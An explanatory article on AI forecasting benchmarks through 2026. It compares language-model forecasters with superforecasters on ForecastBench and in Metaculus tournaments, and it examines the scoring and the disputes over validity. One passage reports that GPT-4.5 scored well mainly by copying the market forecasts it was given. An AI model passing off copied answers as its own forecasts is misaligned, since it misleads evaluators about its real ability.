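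Tournament questions are much easier than Legg's sequences. Organisers try to cover many subjects. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* quotes an article in The Atlantic that mentions questions about coups and deforestation, and explains that the variety is meant to test general ability, not narrow expertise. But organisers need questions that somebody can settle, usually within months, which excludes much of what people want to know.

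Alexander doubts that AI forecasters would beat a trusted expert on how mass immigration will affect Western society over several decades. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a particular kind of US-China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, was not persuaded, partly because AI experts have so far predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

Forecasters can answer many tournament questions fairly well using base rates. In September 2025, ForecastBench asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. A forecaster needs to know little more than how often such records are broken and whether a big competition is coming up. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, describes a survey of people who built bots for a tournament in autumn 2025. Among the makers of the 15 best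 bots, 40% said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half. That 40% is only six people, but the difference is in the expected direction.

A model can score well on a forecasting benchmark without forecasting. In an October 2025 report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger examined questions for which ForecastBench had given models the current forecast from a prediction market or forecasting site. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the other models on these questions mainly by copying the forecasts it was given. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

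Forecasting also involves many skills. Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, argues that asking when AI will be better at "forecasting" is a mistake, because some forecasting tasks are much easier to automate than others. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 events and found that the models' abilities were uneven. Many models were well calibrated, but they misremembered past events, misunderstood data sources, and took in late news more slowly than prediction markets did.

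Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that accuracy differed widely between subjects. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 on health and biology and 0.19 on the environment and energy, though some subjects had few questions. Its overall score worsened from 0.14 to 0.20 when Lu gave it the same news articles but asked it to write a scene, set after the event, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, also found that accuracy varied sharply with the subject and how the question was asked.

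Earlier models were weak at combining probabilities. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models how likely it was that two events would both happen, or that one would happen without the other. The best model scored 0.130. The superforecasters didn't answer these questions, but multiplying their probabilities for the separate events would have given a better score of 0.076.

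Newer models have overtaken all of these. But if forecasting combines several skills, strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and a machine might match the best human forecasters without having every skill they use.

### Does forecasting improve with general ability?

If forecasting depends on general ability, better general models should forecast better even without training in forecasting. Karger and colleagues compared language models' Brier scores (lower is better) with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers to the same request. The correlation was −0.68, so higher-rated models tended to forecast better. Ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in Brier scores, and 100 extra rating points went with a Brier score about 0.03 lower.

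By extending this trend, Karger and colleagues estimated that a model would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of about 1406, with a 95% confidence interval from 1346 to 1633. Grok-3 reached 1402 in February 2025, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025). *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* (Sharma, 2025) reported that a month later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 40 points ahead of its closest rivals, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5. Yet in October superforecasters still led ForecastBench with a score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. These ratings were well inside the interval, but the central estimate was too optimistic, possibly because Arena users also vote for answers they find pleasant to read.

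In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) repeated the comparison with models that couldn't look anything up. They used Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations compete for land and wealth. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and answered questions such as whether a civilisation's treasury would exceed a certain amount by a later turn. Across about 30 models, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard AI tests. The task was hard, and of the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the best averaged 0.220, while the worst averaged 0.313 and so did worse than if it had always answered 50%.

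More capable models do worse on some questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities by giving a range of values with probabilities. In the table, a positive correlation means models with a higher Epoch index were more accurate.

| What the models forecast | Correlation of ability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv games, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
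| Freeciv games, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated series that grow steadily, then drop | +0.61 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US house prices after 2005, 3 years ahead | −0.67 |

The more capable models recognised exponential growth sooner and projected it further, so when the growth stopped, the top of their forecast range was far too high. When forecasting prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

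Yes-or-no questions hide such errors. If the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, a model that predicts 2,000 and one that predicts two million may both give a probability of 95% and so get the same score.

In most of these tests outside the game, the models were given only numbers and had little time to reason. Adding the country and period reversed the result for Covid-19, so that more capable models did better, but made no difference for hyperinflation. In the game, the effect was stronger among models that could reason at length. Greater general ability evidently doesn't improve every part of forecasting, at least for models available in early 2026.

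The positive correlations also call for caution, because developers tend to improve models at nearly everything at once. Almost any two skills will therefore correlate across models, whether or not one depends on the other. Results from Metaculus are better evidence because they compare general ability with effort spent on forecasting itself. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the choice of model mattered most in the first four bot tournaments. Simple bots that used one of the newest models finished in the top five, and better instructions couldn't make a weaker model match them. Elaborate procedures for research and checking helped later, but the gain equalled only about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

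### Predictions of when AI would catch up

In a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani and colleagues tested these views by extending the trend on ForecastBench. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match top human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

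Other projections from past scores were similar. Lu's trend line reached the level of top forecasters before May 2027. On Metaculus's trend, simple bots would beat its Pros around June 2027. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters' median prediction was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, and they were the most bullish about AI of the groups asked, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

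The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, so Cowen was right and Silver was too pessimistic by many years. The main objection, made in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Even if parity came a year or two later, Cowen would be much closer than Silver.

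Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future*, argued in his July 2025 essay "Language Models Still Can't Forecast" that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He suspected that language models might be the wrong tool, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

A year later, de Neufville took the opposite view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). By then, AI had solved important open problems in mathematics, which removed the main reason for doubt. AI forecasters were also doing well in tournaments and could reason through a question much as a skilled person would.

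De Neufville has also changed position on human judgement. People, unlike language models, pick up a feel for how things usually go simply by living. De Neufville had thought this feel was a large part of forecasting, but now suspects that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. A language model can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on past cases and explicit analysis. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

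De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built this system, and so has an interest in its success, but acknowledges that AI forecasters have flaws. They can't open some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections that others would make. The essay also compares the tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

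If de Neufville is right about judgement, the AI-complete argument has a gap, because it depends on a machine needing the same abilities that people use to answer a question. People may use some of those abilities only because they think slowly, and a fast machine can reach an equally good forecast without them.

### Matching people and surpassing them

Superforecasters are human, so matching them can't require more than human intelligence. Whether greater intelligence would produce much better forecasts depends on how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

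Suppose *p* is the best estimate anyone could make of an event's chance from the available evidence, and a forecaster says *f*. The expected Brier score is then *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the forecaster's own error. If *p* is 70%, the first term is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% adds only 0.01. On questions like this, a brilliant forecaster and a fairly good one get nearly the same score. In the multiplication example, chance plays no part, so the whole score depends on ability.

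The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, think that geopolitics is mostly of the first kind. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a similar argument by the researcher Neil Lawrence, that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, and that beyond some point more computing power doesn't help.

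Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a response to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets. Its markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that most of the remaining error is due to chance.

Alexander replies that sport is a special case because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The sports markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than always forecasting 50%, whereas Metaculus's Pros beat that baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Some questions may involve very little chance. For example, someone who fully understood both AI and economics might know almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050.

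Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%, but expects the practical gains to be modest. Alexander estimates that when a prediction market gives 50% to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. These figures rest on loose analogies, including one to the size of computers' lead over people at chess. The 2026 draw fits both Alexander's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander thinks another year or two of scores should show which is right.

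The AI-complete claim holds only for perfect answers to every checkable question, which would take far more than human intelligence. Matching the best people on tournament questions took less, but a system still had to be able to read a question on almost any subject, find the evidence and reason about it. No model built for a single kind of data could do this, and language models became able to do it mainly by getting better at general tasks. In that sense general forecasting needs general intelligence, but a system doesn't need every human ability and doesn't have to make judgements the way people do.

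## ForecastBench: language models against superforecasters

SAGE's software helped mainly with questions for which it could find a data series. A language-model forecaster can also attempt other questions, because it can read them and search for evidence. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, compares such systems with superforecasters on questions that come from data series and on questions that don't.

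### How a language-model forecaster works

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so a forecasting system has to fetch more recent information for it. Xu and colleagues describe the usual design as a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as a web search or a calculation, adds the result to the information it already has, and repeats this until it gives a probability.

In a 2023 Metaculus tournament, GPT-4 answered 23 yes-or-no questions using the background text supplied with each and, for some, the median human forecast. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, found that its Brier score of 0.20 was not significantly better than the score from always answering 50%, while the median human forecast scored 0.07. By February 2024, Jacob Steinhardt's research group had added news search and a fixed series of steps, and the system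 came close to human accuracy on selected questions. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* lists the steps as rephrasing the question, ranking the arguments, adjusting for biases and then forecasting.

Cassi AI, the company whose system led the AI entries on ForecastBench in July 2026, uses a longer series of steps, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described in January in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. One example is a question from September 2025 about whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September. The system first writes smaller questions, perhaps how many casualties there have been so far and how quickly earlier clashes escalated. It turns these into search queries, fetches recent pages through a search service, and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several language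 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that version) then give forecasts with reasons. Another language model reviews the reasoning and produces the final probability.

For questions from forecasting platforms, Cassi compares its forecast with the crowd's. When the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the case and may change the answer. This check improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, about half the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. Cassi's forecasts on these questions therefore draw on the judgement of a human crowd.

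xAI took a much simpler approach. It gave one model, an early version of Grok 4.20, the question and tools to search the web, search posts on X and run code. The model forecast eight times, and xAI averaged the results. In January this system tied with Cassi's for second place, behind the superforecasters. An elaborate procedure is evidently not essential, although Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers, concluded that such design choices matter more once everyone has a leading model.

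Averaging helps because a system's forecast varies from run to run. Suppose one run gives 60% and another gives 80%, and the event happens. Those forecasts score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but a single forecast of 70% scores 0.09. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) combined ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and news search, which lowered its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If they used a simple average, that improvement implies that single runs typically differed from the system's average forecast by about ten percentage points.

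Some systems finish by correcting their calibration. If events that a system forecast at 70% have happened 80% of the time, the correction raises its future 70% forecasts to about 80%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that does this after a supervising model has merged several forecasts. Cassi omits this step because it finds that current models are already broadly calibrated. Yuan and colleagues found that Platt scaling, a standard correction, made the Brier score 1.7% worse. A correction fitted to old questions can make forecasts worse if the system no longer has the same bias on new ones.

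### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. They give it questions with known outcomes, along with information from before those outcomes, and the training software adjusts the model to improve its scores.

Yuan and colleagues used this method to train a small model that corrects another system's forecasts. Language-model forecasters usually handle each question separately, so their answers can contradict one another. For example, a system may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. For each question, the researchers had a language model write related ones, including the question's opposite, the alternative outcomes, and broader or narrower versions. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answered them all, and the small model then revised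 its probabilities using the whole set of answers and the reasons given for them.

The small model was trained on about a year of ForecastBench questions that had resolved by the end of February 2026. Training penalised inaccurate forecasts, contradictions, and large departures from the original answers. On questions released between May and July, the model cut the forecaster's Brier score by 9.3%, to 0.138. Without the written reasons, the reduction was only 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from reconsidering the evidence rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

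Practice on old questions is of little use if the model can find out the answers. It may have learned them in its original training, or a search may return a page written after the event. To guard against such late pages, the company FutureSearch lets its agent search only stored web pages, all collected before the question resolved. Its collection has 1,907 questions, with tens of thousands of pages for each.

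The same leaks can spoil a test on questions that have already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this result rests on two rounds that had already resolved, and Metaculus does not accept such tests as proof of parity. ForecastBench's own leaderboard counts only forecasts submitted before the outcome is known.

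### Two kinds of question

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates by filling in templates from data series. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous year. Others concern share prices, economic figures and records listed on Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions", taken from four platforms where people already forecast: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These include the question about India and Pakistan and one about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

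This split lets the benchmark test whether machines are better at narrow questions and people at general ones. If so, AI systems should do relatively well on dataset questions, which are narrow because there are many like each one and past values show how similar questions would have turned out. Superforecasters should do relatively well on market questions, which are mostly general. A system built on a language model can look up a series and count how often it has risen over a month, even though the language model itself is not a statistical model, and few people would do that for hundreds of questions.

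The superforecasters' results date from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters to answer 200 questions over nine days. Each first answered 20 randomly chosen questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the researchers scored the median. They also gave 500 members of the public 20 questions each and an hour to answer them.

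| Brier score, July 2024 round | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not given market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, was the best of the models tested. Its results fit the old contrast well, as it was more accurate than the public on dataset questions and less accurate on market questions. Superforecasters beat it on both. Without market prices, it trailed them by 0.059 on market questions but only 0.020 on dataset questions. The market figures cover just 76 questions, and many of these were still open. The researchers scored forecasts on open questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome, which favours forecasters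 who agree with the crowd.

Systems that joined later answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the score the market price would have earned. Suppose the market price implies a probability of 80% and a system forecasts 90%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.04 and the system 0.01, so the system's adjusted score is −0.03. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.81, and the adjusted score is +0.17. A negative average means the system was more accurate than the market.

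Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered them. In a simplified example, superforecasters score 0.04 better than an older model on 2024 questions, and a new system scores 0.04 better than that model on 2026 questions. The method would then rate the new system and the superforecasters as equal, although they answered no questions in common. In practice, the institute links them through several models, because it stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model's training data is more than a year out of date.

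### How the gap closed

In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best model by 0.020 on the difficulty-adjusted scores. Bastani and colleagues reported that the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd place from second a year earlier. In January 2026, the gap between superforecasters and the leading AI systems was 0.017.

In March the Forecasting Research Institute moved to its present index, which subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* projected that AI would reach parity in March 2027 on the old scale and in May 2027 on the new one. The dates differ because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Both projections proved too late, though their margins of error were about a year either way.

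AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from three developers, Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the whole benchmark. The p-value here is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap at least as large as Cassi's, but they would show one at least as large as Google DeepMind's only about one time in seven, so superforecasters may well have kept a small lead over that system.

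On market questions, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system in April, scoring 80.3 to its 75.8. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converts these scores to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, which makes the AI system's error about 50% higher. By July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. AI systems caught up on narrow questions only about two months before they caught up on general ones.

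Seventeen newer entries also ranked above superforecasters in July on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions. Three of these, from the company Torchcast, held the top places.

### A baseline from 2024

Besides objecting to the age of the human forecasts, Good Judgment complained that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. It said that teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. The complaint about teamwork is partly wrong, since the nine days included a group stage. But the company usually assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the average in the study, and lets them revise their forecasts as news comes in.

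The comparison uses forecasts from 2024, which could bias it in either direction. If prediction markets have become more accurate since then, superforecasters would have a smaller advantage over them today. If superforecasters now use AI, they may have improved.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis of the benchmark's market questions, shows that changes in the published index over time can be misleading. The superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, meaning they beat the market by that amount. To calculate the index, the institute adds the market's average score over all questions to this adjusted score. In April the average was about 0.056, so the sum was 0.039, which gives an index of 80.3. By August newer questions had raised the average to 0.077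 and the sum to 0.060, which lowered the index to 75.6. The fall therefore doesn't mean that superforecasters got worse, though comparing people and machines on the same day is still valid.

Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' questions were unusually favourable or unfavourable to them. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its forecast is uncertain, so the mix of questions could affect their scores. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

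A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results made the opposite objection, that the comparison was unfair to machines because it set one model against the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. The objection is fair for a single model such as GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi, which combines several models, or to xAI's average of eight forecasts.

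### Data-heavy questions and many attempts

Half of the benchmark's score comes from dataset questions, and Good Judgment's clients rarely ask anything like them. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on market questions. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively dataset questions. Two of the institute's own examples of market questions were whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can base much of either forecast on published statistics.

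Developers can also study the templates and practise on old questions, as Yuan and colleagues did, whereas the superforecasters of 2024 saw the format for the first time. Most questions that have resolved so far had short deadlines, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts several years ahead.

As better evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system was about as accurate as the market and wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based estimates. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. But the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, and the differences in score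 are tiny. A market forecast of 93% has a squared error of only 0.005 when the cut happens.

The number of AI entries raises another problem. Good Judgment reports that one respondent to a survey of experts and superforecasters, which the institute published in February 2026, warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Something like this happened that spring, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved.

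The institute now waits 50 days before it adds a system to the main leaderboard, which removes some of those that scored well by luck. In July, systems from three companies reached roughly the same level, and Cassi and xAI had already led the AI entries in January. Luck may explain which system came first, but it probably doesn't explain why several were so close to the superforecasters.

### The market price

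Each market question comes with the platform's crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline. Superforecasters also had this forecast, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Seeing the market price greatly improves the models' forecasts on market questions. The institute runs its own basic models, which have no web search, both with and without the price. Dominus calculated that their median index on these questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

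Dominus then compared the market with all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. Of these, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the false positives expected from 527 tests. The calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as using the price entrants saw, which was from ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. The test was therefore harder than improving on the supplied price, although a system with web search could have looked up the later one. About a quarter of the entries on the published leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying the price they were given.

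Cassi's best entry and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Cassi was ahead of it by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017, and each result would be statistically significant if tested alone (p-values of 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus thinks it is fair to test them alone because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for their reputation before they had answered any questions. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it was already ahead, presumably on many of the same questions. Cassi and the superforecasters were effectively tied, since the difference of 0.005 between them is well within the margin of error.

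Good Judgment had asked whether the leading systems were making their own forecasts or copying the market, as GPT-4.5 had largely done in 2025. Cassi's index on market questions was 76.6 in August, compared with 70.9 for copying the market, so it must have added something. How it would have done without the price is unknown. *AIA Forecaster*, tested on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. In half of the forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was already within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on it.

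Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides newer evidence that superforecasters can beat a market, although no AI system took part. It compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the November election. Superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was too close to call; a Republican win there would increase superforecasters' lead. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. A single correct judgement that the country was moving towards the Democrats could explain all four results, so they do not count as separate successes.

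### A new round

The institute planned another test of superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. By early December it had published no results. New forecasts would update the old baseline, but Good Judgment fears that another one-off exercise would also soon be out of date. It wants a continuous public contest in which people and machines update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

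Neither plan would cover every kind of forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the institute, Alexander (2026) considers it settled that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Alexander asks how far this extends to less traditional ones, such as conditional questions about how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Alexander adds that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

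Good Judgment praised Metaculus's tournaments between Pros and bots for keeping their human forecasts current, and said the Pros had been winning "by a large margin". That was out of date by December, when Wilson reported that the Pros' average lead over the summer had been only 0.26 points per question.

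## Metaculus: professional forecasters against bots

In Metaculus's tournaments, people and bots answer the same new questions at the same time. This avoids the main objection to ForecastBench, that its human forecasts date from 2024. Metaculus began the series in the third quarter of 2024 and now calls it FutureEval.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 season, whose questions opened between 7 January and 15 April. In that season, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of these, which Metaculus had picked more or less at random. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. Others asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, or were multiple choice.

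Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots' 90 minutes came at the end of those three days, so both sides could use the latest news. Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hid these forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

The Pros had three days to the bots' 90 minutes, but this is a smaller advantage than it sounds because bots do research much faster than people. The Pros could also use AI tools for research, so the tournament compares bots with skilled people who may have had some help from AI.

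The bot team consists of the ten bots that scored best on questions the Pros didn't answer (there were 198 of these in spring). Selecting them on the Pros' own questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on those questions, making the team look better than it was. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. On a numeric question, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible values, and Metaculus averages the ten distributions. It combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

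### The head-to-head score

To compare the two teams on a question, Metaculus looks at the probability each gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the teams gave the same probability, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −13. If it doesn't happen, the bots gave 30% to the outcome and the Pros gave 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about +41. The Pros win more often on such questions, but by smaller margins than the bots do. If the true chance is 80%, the bots will average −2.6 over many questions like this. If it is 70%, they will average +2.8.

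This score penalises confident mistakes even more heavily than the Brier score does. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the bots score −230 on that question. This would lower their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, which is more than the Pros' lead in spring. Some developers therefore stop their bots from giving very high or very low probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 38% of the prize winners in the autumn 2025 bot tournament did this, and that they tended to score higher than the other winners.

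### The record since 2024

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season that included Pros. The last column converts that score into the probability the bot team would have given to what happened if the Pros had given it 80%.

| Season | Bot team's average | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
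| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 80% |

The interval for summer 2026 is an estimate worked out from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported.

Through mid-2025 the bots seemed to be falling further behind the Pros, even though language models were improving. One likely reason is that the tournaments had only yes-or-no questions in 2024 but added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which the bots handled badly. The Pros may also have improved. Those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

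The bots were getting better, at least compared with one another. Metaculus had kept a simple bot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with only small changes to its instructions and news source. It came fourth of 55 bots in the first season and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. Rankings are a rough measure, partly because the entrants change, but such a large fall is hard to explain unless the newer bots were better.

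Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the gap shrank from 20 points to just over one. The intervals for these two seasons, which had 93 and 99 shared questions, are far from overlapping, so luck is a poor explanation. The change in question types also explains little. The spring tournament had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, but if the bots had kept their mid-2025 score on each type, the spring mix would have raised their average only from −20.0 to about −18.7. Nor do the time limits explain the smaller gap, since the Pros had a day longer to answer each question and the bots had half an hour less.

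### Why the result is not yet a tie

A gap that is not statistically significant could be due to luck, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal. With few questions, luck can produce quite a large gap. The spring result is as consistent with a true bot lead of two points as with a true Pro lead of almost five, which is equivalent to the Pros giving 80% where the bots give 76%. Metaculus warns against calling the season a tie.

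To show that two teams are equally good for practical purposes, we have to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole interval for the gap between them falls within it. If five points is too small to matter, the spring result barely qualifies as a draw. The summer result doesn't, because its interval is too wide, even though the gap was smaller. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a Pro lead of about one point, with an interval from a four-point Pro lead to a two-point bot lead.

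If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, it would take about 800 shared questions to distinguish a steady Pro lead of 1.25 points from chance. That is eight seasons at their present size, or nearly three years, and the bots will change a great deal in that time.

The Pros look much better on another spring measure, having outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But the bots won by larger margins when they won, as happens when one team is more confident than the other. In the earlier example, if the event's true chance is 70%, the Pros' forecast of 80% beats the bots' 70% on seven questions out of ten but still gets a worse average score. The Pros may have been more confident than the bots in spring without being more accurate.

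### Question types

The averages also combine types of question on which the bots did very differently.

| Bot team's average score | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.5 (63 questions) |
| Multiple-choice questions | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.0 (9 questions) |
| Numeric questions | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.5 (27 questions) |

In spring the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numeric ones. This resembles the old division of work between human judgement and statistical models, since numeric questions more often come with a data series. But Metaculus advises giving these results little weight because the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. The pattern, if real, is also new, since a year earlier the bots had done worse on numeric questions than on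 yes-or-no ones.

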